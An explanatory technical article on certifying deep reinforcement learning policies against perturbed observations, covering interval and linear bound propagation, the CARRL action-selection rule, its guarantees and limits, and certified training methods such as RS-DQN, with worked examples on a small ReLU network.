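# Certifying reinforcement learning policies with lower bounds on action values, and where the certificates stop holding

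## Perturbed observations, action values and bounds on a network's output

Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to train a program, called the agent, to act. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a numerical reward, and the environment then moves to a new state. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy. In deep reinforcement learning a neural network supplies that rule, and a small, carefully chosen change to the network's input can change its output completely. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, cite an attack of this kind that made an autonomous vehicle swerve into another lane.

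Engineers can test an agent against known attacks, but passing is weak evidence that the agent will withstand a better attack. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows an image of an eight that a network still read correctly after 200 steps of a standard gradient attack from 10 random starting points. Exhaustive search then found a change within the same size limit that made the network read it as a two. Certified defences aim for a proof instead. Some use smoothing, which adds random noise to the observations, and prove properties of the agent's average behaviour. Others compute bounds on the network's output that hold for every observation the attacker could supply.

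### States, rewards and action values

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, so later rewards count for less. The return is the sum of an episode's discounted rewards. With γ = 0.9, rewards of 1, 0 and 10 on three successive steps give a return of 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 9.1.

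The action value, or Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. A deep Q-network (DQN) takes the state as input and outputs an estimate of this value for each action. The agent takes the action with the largest output. If the two largest outputs are 2 and 1.2, it takes the action with output 2, so an attacker who can reverse the order of those two outputs can change the agent's action.

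These outputs are estimates. Everett and colleagues use "Q-values" to mean the network's approximation, and they assume that training has brought it to the optimal values. A proven bound on the output is therefore a bound on the estimate and does not establish whether the estimate is accurate.

### What the attacker may do

The attack happens at test time, when the network's weights are fixed. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) model the attacker as a function ν that replaces the true state s with an observation ν(s) from a permitted set B(s). The agent chooses its action based on ν(s), but the environment computes the reward and the next state from s. In their example, a car plans its route from GPS. An error in the coordinates doesn't change the car's actual position, but the car steers by the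 wrong coordinates and hits a wall.

So the attacker can do harm only through the agent's actions. Even so, in a three-state toy environment from Zhang and colleagues, the policy that is optimal without an attack earns nothing when the attacker shows the agent the wrong state every time. A policy that picks actions at random still earns a positive reward, because it ignores its observations. The value under attack is the expected return when the attacker may alter the current observation and every later one. An ordinary action value differs because it is defined for an agent that reads all later states correctly.

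The permitted set is usually a perturbation ball, the set of all observations within a distance epsilon (ε) of the true state. Under the most common distance, the ℓ∞ norm, each coordinate may move by at most ε. A single ε suits images, where every pixel has the same scale. A robot's inputs mix positions, angles and speeds, so Everett and colleagues allow a separate ε for each input, which can be zero for any input the agent knows exactly.

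The agent never sees the true state, but a defender can center the ball on the observation instead. Distance is symmetric, so if the observation lies within ε of the true state, the true state lies within ε of the observation. The ball is guaranteed to contain the true state only if the assumed ε is at least as large as the attacker's.

### The exact minimum, and why it is slow to find

A network small enough for hand calculation shows the whole problem. Its state is a single number, the observation is s = 1 and ε = 0.5, so the true state lies somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5. The network has two hidden units of the most common type, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which outputs max(0, z) for an input z. One computes ReLU(s), the other ReLU(1 − s), and the value of action a1 is

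Q(a1) = 2 ReLU(s) + 2 ReLU(1 − s).

At the observation itself this is 2 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 2. How low can it go inside the ball?

The unit ReLU(s) is on throughout, since s is always positive. The unit ReLU(1 − s) switches off at s = 1, so there are two cases:

- For s from 0.5 to 1, Q(a1) = 2s + 2(1 − s) = 2.
- For s from 1 to 1.5, Q(a1) = 2s, which runs from 2 to 3.

The true minimum is 2 and the true maximum is 3.

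One switching unit gave two cases, so n of them can give 2^n. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) show in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their tool splits into cases only when it has to. They tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of prototype collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft. These networks are close relatives of a DQN. Each has 300 ReLU units and scores five steering advisories, and the lowest score is the best. For one test point, proving that no shift of up to 0.01 in the inputs could change the advice took 6 seconds. For shifts of up to 0.1 it took 14,560 seconds, or about four hours, which is too slow for checking advice in flight.

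Even approximating the smallest successful perturbation is hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find it to within a factor of roughly ln n for a network of n neurons, when perturbations are measured by the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates. Fast methods therefore guarantee only that their lower bound is never above the true minimum, not that it is close.

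### Interval propagation

The method that needs the least computation passes a range of numbers through the network instead of a single number. Gowal and colleagues write each range as a centre μ and a radius r. A linear layer with weights W and biases b turns these into a centre Wμ + b and a radius |W|r, where |W| is W with each entry replaced by its absolute value. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the two ends of the range gives the ends of the output range.

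On the small network:

1. The input has centre 1 and radius 0.5, so s lies in [0.5, 1.5].
2. The input to ReLU(s) has the same range. The input to ReLU(1 − s) has centre 0 and radius 0.5, so it lies in [−0.5, 0.5].
3. After the ReLUs the ranges are [0.5, 1.5] and [0, 0.5].
4. The lower bound on Q(a1) is 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0 = 1. The upper bound is 2 × 1.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 4.

The bound of 1 is correct but far too pessimistic. ReLU(s) reaches 0.5 only at s = 0.5, while ReLU(1 − s) reaches 0 only when s is at least 1, so no single state does both. Interval propagation combines the worst case of each unit as if the units had separate inputs, and in a deep network this makes the bounds looser from layer to layer.

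In return, it is very fast, taking about as much computation as running the network twice. It also works much better on networks trained with the bound in mind. Gowal and colleagues trained a handwritten-digit classifier this way and, for ε = 0.3, cut the verified error rate (the share of test images for which the right answer could not be proved safe) from the previous best of 19.32% to 8.05%.

### Linear relaxation of a ReLU unit

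Keeping s in the calculation as a variable for as long as possible reduces the slack. Linear layers allow this without any loss. The ReLU is the obstacle, and Weng and colleagues' Fast-Lin method handles it by bounding each unit between two straight lines.

Suppose interval bounds or an earlier pass have shown that a unit's input z lies between l and u. If both are positive the unit is active and passes z on unchanged. If both are negative it is inactive and outputs 0. If l is negative and u positive, the unit is undecided, and then

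u/(u − l) × z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) × (z − l).

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the range. The lower line runs parallel to it through the origin.

In the example ReLU(s) is active, so it equals s. ReLU(1 − s) is undecided with l = −0.5 and u = 0.5, which gives a slope of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5 and a lower line of 0.5(1 − s). Its weight in the output is positive, so a lower bound on the output needs the lower line; a negative weight would call for the upper one. Substituting,

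Q(a1) ≥ 2s + 2 × 0.5(1 − s) = s + 1.

On the interval from 0.5 to 1.5, this is smallest at s = 0.5, where it equals 1.5. The upper line gives Q(a1) ≤ 2s + 2 × 0.5(1.5 − s) = s + 1.5, which is at most 3.

| Method | Lower bound on Q(a1) | Upper bound on Q(a1) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, by cases | 2 | 3 |
| Linear relaxation | 1.5 | 3 |
| Interval propagation | 1 | 4 |

The procedure is the same for a larger network. It treats each hidden layer in turn as the output to get l and u for its units, then works back from the real output to the input. The result is a linear function of the state, A·s + c, that lies below the network's output everywhere in the ball. For the ℓ∞ ball around an observation, the minimum of this function can be computed without a search. It is the function's value at the observation minus the sum of ε|A_i| over the inputs, which here is again 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5. Everett and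 colleagues used this formula to build CARRL, a rule that picks the action with the highest guaranteed lower bound.

Any slope α between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line for the ReLU. *Fast Training of Provably Robust Neural Networks by SingleProp* (2021) notes that a successor method, CROWN, lets the lower slope differ from the upper one. In the example, the lower bound is 1 + α, so slope 0 gives 1, Fast-Lin's slope gives 1.5, and slope 1 happens to give the exact answer, 2. A full linear program can use the lines of slope 0 and slope 1 together and also gives 2, but it takes much longer on a network of realistic size.

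*SingleProp* also describes Fast-Lin's bounds as tighter than interval bounds. This is true in the example and usually true elsewhere, but not always. Without the term 2 ReLU(s), only 2 ReLU(1 − s) is left. The relaxation bounds it below by 1 − s, which falls to −0.5 at s = 1.5, while interval propagation gives the exact lower bound of 0. A program can compute both bounds and keep the higher.

Weng and colleagues measured how much the relaxation loses in practice by comparing the largest ε at which each method could still prove an image classifier's answer safe. On a toy network with two layers of 20 neurons, Fast-Lin certified an average ε of 0.0309, about 40% of the exact value of 0.0777, and ran more than 10,000 times faster than the exact method. Lütjens, Everett and How (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, overstate the bound's accuracy when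 they describe it as within 10% of the true one. The 10% in Weng and colleagues' results is the usual gap between Fast-Lin and linear programming, which is itself a relaxation.

Current tools start with linear bounds that are quick to compute and, when those are too loose, split the problem into cases. Splitting the example at s = 1 leaves no undecided unit on either side, so the linear bound becomes exact. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that this combination, run on graphics processors, again performed best. α,β-CROWN, a descendant of Fast-Lin that also tunes the slopes, won. Vibecheck, a verifier written over two months by the AI tool Claude Code at its developers' direction, came second. Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, some of which had once taken days, within a limit of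 116 seconds each. On a set of deliberately hard image-classifier problems, the best tool settled 63.3%.

Exact answers are now practical for checking a small network before deployment, but an agent that must act several times a second still needs something like the one-pass bounds. The tools can also have bugs. The organisers counted 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner.

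### Verified and certified

What does a bound prove about a decision? Everett and colleagues use an appendix to separate two words that the literature often mixes. A network is verified robust at an input if no perturbation in the permitted set can change its decision. A certificate is information that puts a number on the quality of a solution. In their case it limits how much action value the agent can lose by not knowing the true state. (Their 2019 paper had drawn the line elsewhere, with "verification" for exact methods and "certification" for relaxed ones.)

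Give the small network another action, a2, with a constant value, and the difference shows.

If a2 is worth 1.2, the agent picks a1, and the linear bound of 1.5 verifies the decision by proving that a1 stays ahead everywhere in the ball. The interval bound of 1 is below 1.2, so it cannot show whether a1 stays ahead. If a2 is worth 1.8, a1 is still always better, because its true minimum is 2. The linear bound of 1.5 is now too low to prove this, but a tighter method, such as splitting into cases or the full linear program, would. Relaxed methods in general are sound, meaning that whatever they prove is true, but incomplete, meaning that they sometimes cannot settle the question.

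Now let a2 be worth 2.5. At the observation s = 1, the agent picks a2 because a1 is worth only 2, but at any state above 1.25 it would pick a1. The decision can change within the ball, so no correct method will verify it. A certificate can still guarantee that the loss from choosing a2 is at most 0.5, because no action is worth more than 3 anywhere in the ball and a2 is worth 2.5.

Conversely, when a2's value is 1.2, the choice of a1 is verified and loses no value, yet subtracting the chosen action's lower bound from the highest upper bound still gives 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. The 3 and the 1.5 are both values of a1, at opposite ends of the ball. When both actions' values vary with the state, Weng and colleagues' advice for classifiers to bound the difference between the two outputs directly also applies, because it avoids subtracting extremes that never occur together.

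Both kinds of result are per-step certificates, proofs about a single decision. Many authors call an action "certified" when they have proved that it cannot change. Everett and colleagues call this verification.

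## CARRL: choosing the action with the highest guaranteed lower bound

An agent still has to act when verification fails. An image classifier can flag a doubtful answer for a person to review, but a robot approaching a pedestrian has to steer at every step. Its possible mistakes also differ in severity, since passing a little too wide is much less serious than a collision. CARRL (Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning) therefore uses the bounds to choose the action. Lütjens and colleagues introduced the method in 2019, and the same three researchers extended it in a 2021 journal version (Everett and colleagues).

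CARRL is added to a DQN after ordinary training on true states, and it changes only how the agent picks an action. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed their own training method, saw this reliance on an existing policy as a limitation, but it lets engineers defend a network they already have.

### The exact rule and the fast rule

An ordinary DQN picks the action with the largest value at the observation, s_obs. Everett and colleagues replace that value with the lowest one anywhere in the perturbation ball B around the observation:

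Q_min(a) = the minimum of Q(s, a) over all states s in B

a* = the action with the largest Q_min(a)

In CARRL, the robust-optimal action a* is the one with the highest guaranteed lower bound. The rule takes a separate minimum for each action, so the score for a left turn may be based on a different state from the score for a right turn. Only one of these can be the true state, so the rule is pessimistic even when the minima are exact.

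Exact minima usually take too long to compute between two decisions. CARRL substitutes Q_low(a), the guaranteed lower bound from the Fast-Lin relaxation:

a_CARRL = the action with the largest Q_low(a)

For every action, Q(s_obs, a) ≥ Q_min(a) ≥ Q_low(a). When ε is zero, the three are equal and CARRL acts exactly like the DQN. The 2019 paper defined its "optimal" action directly through the lower bound. The extension distinguishes the exact rule from the fast one, which makes it possible to ask when both choose the same action.

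### A separate epsilon for each input

Fast-Lin's lower bound for each action is a linear function of the state, A·s + c. Weng and colleagues minimised this function for a single ε, and Lütjens and colleagues generalised the result to a separate ε for each input. The derivation takes three steps:

1. Write any state in the ball as s = s_obs + ε ⊙ y. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and y is a vector whose ℓp norm is at most 1.
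2. Substitute this into the linear function, which becomes A·s_obs + c + (ε ⊙ A)·y.
3. Minimise over y, which appears only in the last term. The lowest value of that term is −‖ε ⊙ A‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The ℓq norm in step 3 is the dual norm of ℓp, meaning the largest value a dot product can reach when one of its two vectors has an ℓp norm of at most 1. The result is

Q_low(a) = A·s_obs + c − ‖ε ⊙ A‖q.

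Suppose the bound has two inputs, with slopes A = (3, −4) and allowances ε = (0.1, 0.2), so that ε ⊙ A = (0.3, −0.8). Under the ℓ∞ norm the attacker can use both allowances in full. The dual norm is then ℓ1, the sum of absolute values, and the worst case lowers the bound by 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1. Under ℓ2 the worst case lowers it by √(0.09 + 0.64), or about 0.85. Under ℓ1 the changes to the inputs, as fractions of their allowances, can sum to at most 1, so the attacker does best by changing only the second input, which lowers the bound by 0.8.

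To cover both inputs, a single ε would have to be 0.2, which under ℓ∞ would lower the bound by 0.2 × 7 = 1.4 instead of 1.1. An input with an allowance of zero drops out of the formula.

### A second action for the small network

This example uses the small network again, with observation 1, ε = 0.5, and a2 worth 1.2 in every state. All methods bound a constant exactly, so their bounds differ only for a1.

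| Method | Bounds on Q(a1) | Action chosen | Certificate for that action | Largest loss actually possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, by cases | 2 to 3 | a1 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 0 |
| Linear relaxation | 1.5 to 3 | a1 | 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 | 0 |
| Interval propagation | 1 to 4 | a2 | 4 − 1.2 = 2.8 | 1.8 |

With linear bounds, the agent compares 1.5 with 1.2 and takes a1, which is the better action everywhere in the ball. With interval bounds, it compares 1 with 1.2 and takes a2. It then loses 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 in value if the observation is correct, and 1.8 if the true state is 1.5.

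An undefended DQN would have chosen a1 at every point in the ball, so no attack could have changed its decision. The defence caused the mistake because the interval method underestimates a1's score by 1 but does not underestimate a2's. Lowering both scores by the same amount would have left a1 ahead.

### What the rule guarantees

Everett and colleagues make three claims, and only the last of them holds for CARRL without further conditions.

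The exact rule will not choose an action a′ if a′ is worth q′ or less in at least one state in the ball and some other action is worth more than q′ in every state in the ball. Q_min(a′) is then at most q′, while the other action's Q_min is above q′, so a′ cannot have the largest minimum. An undefended DQN lacks this protection because it uses only the action values at the observation, where a′ may have the highest value.

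The claim holds for the exact rule but not always for the fast one, which uses interval bounds. In the small network with q′ = 1.2, action a2 is worth at most 1.2 everywhere and a1 is worth more everywhere, yet the fast rule picks a2. CARRL still gives a weaker guarantee. At every state in the ball, the action it chooses is worth at least the highest lower bound it found, so the action is acceptable if that bound is.

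CARRL picks the robust-optimal action if Q_low is a strictly increasing function of Q_min. For a finite set of actions at one observation, this means that the lower bounds rank the actions in the same order as the exact minima. The linear bounds in the example meet this condition (1.5 and 1.2 are in the same order as 2 and 1.2), but the interval bounds do not.

An agent cannot check the order directly without knowing the exact minima, but it can check whether every ReLU unit is either active or inactive throughout the ball. If so, the relaxation approximates nothing and the bound is exact. At an observation of 1.6 in the small network, s stays between 1.1 and 2.1, so s is always positive, 1 − s is always negative, and neither unit is undecided. Enlarging the ball can only add undecided units, so the check is most likely to fail for the large perturbations that make a defence worth having.

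**The sub-optimality certificate.** Let s0 be the true state and a** the best action there. The agent knows neither. It can still limit how much value it gives up:

0 ≤ Q(s0, a**) − Q(s0, a_CARRL) ≤ max Q_up(a) − Q_low(a_CARRL)

Here Q_up(a) is the guaranteed upper bound on an action's value, and the maximum runs over all actions. The proof goes as follows:

1. The loss cannot be negative, because a** is by definition the best action at s0.
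2. The true state lies in the ball, so Q(s0, a**) is at most Q_up(a**), and therefore at most the largest upper bound of any action.
3. For the same reason, Q(s0, a_CARRL) is at least Q_low(a_CARRL).
4. Subtracting the lower limit in step 3 from the upper limit in step 2 gives the right-hand side.

The derivation doesn't depend on how the agent chose its action, so the same formula certifies any action, including the one an undefended DQN would take. CARRL's choice is special only because it makes the certificate as small as possible. The largest upper bound is the same whichever action the agent picks, so the action with the highest lower bound leaves the smallest gap between the two.

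### A tighter certificate

The certificate of 1.5 for a1 compares a1 with itself at opposite ends of the ball. Tighter bounds could reduce it only to 1, since the exact maximum and minimum give 3 − 2 = 1.

Bounding the difference between two actions at the same state removes this error. The loss from choosing a1 is the largest of the differences Q(s0, b) − Q(s0, a1) over all actions b. This difference is zero for b = a1 and at most 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3 for b = a2, where Q(s0, b) is 1.2, so the certificate falls from 1.5 to 0.

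The gain can be larger when actions share hidden units. Suppose a2 were instead worth exactly 0.1 less than a1 in every state. Linear bounds put a2's value between 1.4 and 2.9. Subtracting a1's lower bound of 1.5 from a2's upper bound of 2.9 would allow a2 to be worth as much as 1.4 more than a1. Gowal and colleagues avoid this in classifiers by merging the subtraction into the network's last layer before computing bounds. The merged output's weights are one action's weights minus the other's. Here they cancel on both hidden units, so the difference is exactly −0.1.

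The added computation is modest. With 11 actions, comparing the chosen one with the others requires ten such differences, and all ten can reuse the bounds already found for the hidden layers. Everett and colleagues nevertheless define their certificate with separate bounds.

### Gaussian noise, sensitivity and other kinds of policy

Sensor noise often follows a bell curve and has no maximum, so no finite ball is sure to contain the true state. Everett and colleagues suggest setting ε to twice the sensor's standard deviation, which covers the error with about 95% confidence. That figure applies to one input at one step. With four independently noisy inputs, all four errors stay within range only about 83% of the time. With one input, 20 independent readings in a row all stay within range about 39% of the time.

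A variant of the rule also penalises actions whose value depends heavily on the exact state. It scores each action as Q_min(a) − λ(Q_max(a) − Q_min(a)), where Q_max is the highest value in the ball and the designer chooses λ. With λ = 0 the variant reduces to the exact rule, and with a very large λ it picks the least sensitive action. In the small network, a1 scores 2 − λ and a2 scores 1.2, so the agent switches to a2 once λ exceeds 0.8. With the linear bounds in place of exact values, it switches at 0.2, because slack in the bounds adds to the penalty just as real sensitivity does.

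The method also works for networks that output a preference score for each action instead of an estimated return. The agent takes the action whose score has the highest lower bound. The certificate then bounds a difference in scores, which does not correspond to a fixed difference in reward.

### Pedestrians, a balancing pole and Pong

In the main test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal without hitting one other moving agent. It travelled at 1 metre per second and chose among 11 changes of heading, ranging from 30 degrees left to 30 degrees right. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal, −0.25 for a collision, and 0 otherwise. The DQN had two layers of 64 units. Everett and colleagues perturbed only the other agent's measured position, setting ε to zero for every other input. In these tests the other agent walked straight to its goal without trying to avoid the robot. Each data point averaged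 100 trials on each of 5 random seeds.

The undefended DQN collided much more often as the attack or the noise grew. Raising CARRL's ε reduced collisions, most of all under the largest perturbations. Reward rose with ε up to about 0.1 metres and then fell because the robot became too cautious. In an example from Lütjens and colleagues, with position noise of up to 0.4 metres, the DQN drove into the other agent, but CARRL with ε = 0.1 went around it and reached the goal.

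The certificate requires the true position to lie inside the ball, so it did not apply at most steps of that example. When two coordinates each have a uniform error of up to 0.4, both errors are below 0.1 only one time in 16. Under the strongest attack, which moved each coordinate by 0.23 metres, a ball with ε = 0.1 never contained the true position. The cautious rule did improve results in these settings, but this is an experimental finding that the proof does not predict.

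A simpler way to be cautious is to treat the other agent as larger than it is. In two situations that Everett and colleagues plotted, this gave every action a lower value than CARRL's guaranteed bound did, so it was more pessimistic than the provable worst case. A larger radius also cannot represent how the other agent moves, which the action values reflect to some extent.

The second test was cartpole, a standard task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The agent earns 1 for every step, up to 200. The perturbation applied equally to all four inputs, which are the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. An attack with ε = 0.075 cut the DQN's reward from 200 to 105. The task measures the angle in radians, so 0.075 is about 4.3 degrees, and an episode ends when the pole tilts 12 degrees. With its own ε set to 0.1, CARRL restored the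 reward to 200. The certificate did apply in this test, because CARRL's ε was larger than the attacker's. In the 2019 paper, CARRL recovered only part of the reward lost to random noise, raising it from 141 to 180 with a noise range of 0.25 and its own ε at 0.05.

The cartpole network had two layers of four units. Eight ReLU units have at most 256 on-off patterns, so a program could have found the exact minimum by checking each one. The result shows that pessimistic action selection helps on this task, but it is weak evidence that the relaxation scales to larger networks.

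Atari Pong is a much larger problem, with four 84 × 84 images as input, but the test there did not use the relaxation. The attacker moved the ball down by a fixed number of pixels, up to 7. The defender listed every true position the ball might have had, ran the DQN on each and took the lowest value of each action. The list was short enough to check in full, so the minimum was exact and the agent followed the exact rule. Over 50 games per setting, reward was highest when the defender's ε was about equal to the attacker's.

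This attack was unusually easy to defend against because the defender knew that only the ball would move, and only downward. A defender who also knew the size of the shift could have undone it by moving the ball back up, except near the edge of the playing area. An attacker who can change every pixel independently is much harder to defend against, and the Pong test does not cover that case.

### Speed and the cost of loose bounds

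In the 2021 version, a decision took 0.68 milliseconds with bounds and 0.24 without in cartpole, and 1.85 with bounds and 0.30 without in the pedestrian task. The 2019 implementation took about 20 milliseconds because it queried the network separately for each of the 11 actions. All these times are fast enough for a robot that decides several times a second, though the networks were small.

Everett and colleagues also asked whether tighter bounds would lead to better decisions. They replaced Fast-Lin with the full linear program, which takes much longer, and compared the two over 60 episodes of the pedestrian task. For ε below 0.1, the two methods chose the same action at more than 99% of steps. At larger ε, they agreed less often as Fast-Lin's bounds loosened. In one situation, the lowest value found by sampling the ball was 0.3, while the guaranteed bound was 0.16.

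This agreement is good evidence that the linear program would have been a waste of time at small ε, but weaker evidence that CARRL matches the exact rule. The linear program is also a relaxation, so both methods could choose the same action where the exact rule would choose another. They also agree by construction at ε = 0, so some of the agreement at small values is to be expected. A comparison with exact minima, or a count of how often CARRL departed from the plain DQN, would have been more informative.

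### An attacker who ignores the defence

The main weakness in the evidence is the simulated attacker. It assumes that the agent follows the ordinary DQN rule rather than CARRL, finds the action with the lowest value at the true state, and looks for an observation that would make a DQN choose it. It also searches with only a single step along the sign of the gradient, which moves every perturbed input by its full allowance. In the pedestrian task only two coordinates could move, so the false position was nearly always one of the four corners of a small square. Everett and colleagues sampled squares of this kind exhaustively to illustrate their bounds, so a stronger search would have been feasible.

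In the small network, CARRL's lower bounds create a weakness that a DQN doesn't have. When the true state is 1.2, a1 is worth 2.4 and a2 is worth 1.2. If the agent uses interval bounds and sees the true state, its lower bound on a1 is 1.4 and it correctly takes a1. If an attacker shows it 1.0 instead, the bound drops to 1 and the agent takes a2, losing 1.2. An attacker targeting a DQN would never find this attack, because a DQN takes a1 at every observation.

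An attacker who knows the rule would choose the observation that makes the agent's chosen action as bad as possible at the true state. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, train their agents against this kind of attacker. They also point out that, even with exact minima, the agent may guard against states as far as 2ε from the true one, because the attacker can move the observation by ε and the agent then considers every state within ε of that observation. Their agent uses earlier observations to rule out states it could not have reached, whereas CARRL considers the full ball at every step.

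Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng ran better tests of the decision rule in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (November 2026). They separated the effects of pessimistic training and of choosing by the worst case at test time, and found that most of the protection came from the choice at test time. The experiment closest to CARRL used ordinary cartpole DQNs with no further training. At ε = 0.05, random noise cut their average return from 500 to 291, and a search over 32 false observations, scored against the decision rule in use, cut it to 300. When the same networks chose by the worst case, their average return stayed at 500 in both tests.

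This is better evidence for the idea behind CARRL than for its bounds. Venkatesh and colleagues took the minimum over 16 sample points, which proves nothing about the points between them. They also used the cart's equations of motion to shrink the set of possible states, an advantage CARRL does not have. With fine-tuned versions of the networks, the search slowed each decision by a factor of about 34.

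Their results also show how much the score depends on the particular network. Five ordinary DQNs that differed only in their training seed scored between 116 and 500 under the same random noise. Everett and colleagues' cartpole result comes from a single network, and their 200 seeds varied only the starting conditions.

Attackers who adapt to the defence reduce its advantage. Venkatesh and colleagues trained attackers against each decision rule on a 5 × 5 grid, where the attacker could report a neighbouring cell as the agent's position. With action values learned by the ordinary update, the worst-case rule had an average return of −352 against attackers who could not see which states the agent still considered possible, and −611 against attackers who could. The ordinary rule, using the same values, averaged −564 against attackers trained against it, slightly better than −611. When each rule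 instead faced the most damaging of 21 attackers and no attack, the worst-case rule did better on 76.4% of seeds.

CARRL's rule depends only on the current observation, the network and ε. An attacker who knows the network and ε can therefore compute the agent's response to any false observation, without access to the agent's memory. Neither CARRL paper reports an attack that uses this knowledge, so the reported rewards may be higher than the agent would earn against such an attacker.

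### When the network's values are wrong

All three claims hold for the network's outputs, however poorly it was trained. They apply to reward only if those outputs equal the optimal action values, and Everett and colleagues acknowledge that real training does not achieve this.

If every output is within α of the optimal value, they suggest lowering each lower bound by α and raising each upper bound by α. All the lower bounds fall by the same amount, so the agent's choice stays the same, but the certificate grows by 2α. For a1 in the small network, it becomes 1.5 + 2α. The network's value for a1 is 0.8 higher than its value for a2 at the observed state, so if α exceeds 0.4, a2 could be the better action there and CARRL would still choose a1.

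The correction requires a value for α, which ordinary deep Q-learning does not supply. Even if α is zero, the optimal values describe an agent that observes every later state correctly, so the certificate does not cover attacks after the current step.

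## RS-DQN, SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN: training networks so that their actions can be certified

CARRL computes bounds for a trained network without changing it. This worked for the small networks in cartpole and the pedestrian task, but the bounds prove almost nothing for a network that plays Atari games from images. In *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Fischer, Stalder and colleagues (2019) searched for the largest change in pixel brightness under which they could prove that a DQN's action stays the same. On a scale of 256 brightness levels, the average provable change was 0.000 levels on four of five games and 0.001 on the fifth. Zhang and colleagues tried changes of one full level on four games and could not certify any step.

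The alternative is to train the network so that its bounds stay tight. RS-DQN, SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN all do this, with different losses.

### Why ordinary training leaves so little to certify

Part of the reason is that attacks do change the actions, and no correct method will certify an action that an attack can change. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, an attack of one brightness level lowered the score of Zhang and colleagues' DQN from 21 to −21.

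The bounds are also far too loose. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the layer sizes of the usual Atari network. Each unit sums 64 inputs in the first layer, then 512, 576, 3,136 and 512 in the next four. Suppose each weight of a unit with n inputs has size 1/√n, which is typical before training. Interval propagation multiplies the radius by n × 1/√n = √n at every layer. Even if the ReLUs halve the radius four times, it grows from 1/255 at the input to about 1,350 at the output. Rewards in these experiments lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.99, so no action can be worth more than 100. Training changes the weights, but the ordinary loss does not limit this growth.

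Training against attacks doesn't make an agent's actions certifiable either. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained one version of an agent using a gradient attack to search for the worst observation, and another using intervals to bound the worst case. In the game RoadRunner, the attack-trained agent scored 49,700 normally and 43,286 under attack, yet its action certification rate was zero in all four games. An attack gives a lower estimate of the worst case and an interval bound gives an upper estimate, so training that reduces the lower estimate can leave the upper one as large as before.

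A bound can go into the loss because it is a formula in the network's weights, so gradient descent can improve it like any other quantity. In the small network, replace the first weight of a1 with w:

Q(a1) = w ReLU(s) + 2 ReLU(1 − s).

At the observation s = 1 with ε = 0.5, the interval lower bound on the value of a1 is 0.5w. With w = 2, the bound is 1, which is too low to certify a1 against an action whose value is 1.2. Raising w to 2.6 lifts the bound to 1.3 and certifies a1, but it also raises the network's estimate at the observation from 2 to 2.6. If 2 was correct, the certified network overestimates the value by 0.6.

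Training therefore still needs the ordinary DQN loss, which keeps the estimates accurate. When action a in state s yields reward r and leads to state s′, the loss compares Q(s, a) with the target

y = r + γ × the largest Q′(s′, a′) over all actions a′,

where Q′ is a slightly older copy of the network. The three systems differ in how they combine this loss with the bounds.

### RS-DQN: a second network that acts

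Fischer and colleagues keep the two aims apart by using two networks of the same design. The Q network estimates action values and the student network, S, plays the game. Training repeats three steps:

1. S plays, and the program stores the states, actions and rewards.
2. Q learns from the stored data with the ordinary loss.
3. S learns to pick the action that Q rates highest, for every observation in the perturbation ball.

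After training, only S selects actions. Q's loss does not include the bounds, so they cannot distort its estimates directly, but S's actions still determine which states Q is trained on.

Both networks have a "dueling" design, with one output V(s) for the value of the state and one output A(s, a) for the advantage of each action over the others. V adds the same amount to every action, so A alone decides which action wins. Writing t for the action that Q rates highest, the student's loss is

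(V_Q(s) − V_S(s))² + λ H(A_S(s), t) + (1 − λ) L_I(A_S(B), t).

H is the cross-entropy, a standard classification loss that is small when the score for t is far above the rest. L_I is a similar loss computed from the ranges that interval propagation gives for A_S over the whole ball B. Between frame 500,000 and frame 4 million, λ falls from 1 to 0 and ε rises from 0 to one brightness level. (The training command in the paper's appendix appears to stop at an equal mix of the two terms, which matters to anyone repeating the experiment.)

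The certificate guarantees that S picks the same action for every observation in the ball, but not that Q would have picked that action. It also gives no lower bound on the return, because the cross-entropy loss trains A_S as a set of preference scores, while CARRL's certificate needs values in units of reward.

Fischer and colleagues tested RS-DQN on five games, with 15 evaluation episodes of each. The radius is the largest provable change, in brightness levels.

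| Game | DQN score | RS-DQN score | RS-DQN certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.00 | 32.53 | 2.03 |
| Boxing | 95.87 | 90.47 | 1.38 |
| Bank Heist | 222.00 | 154.00 | 1.37 |
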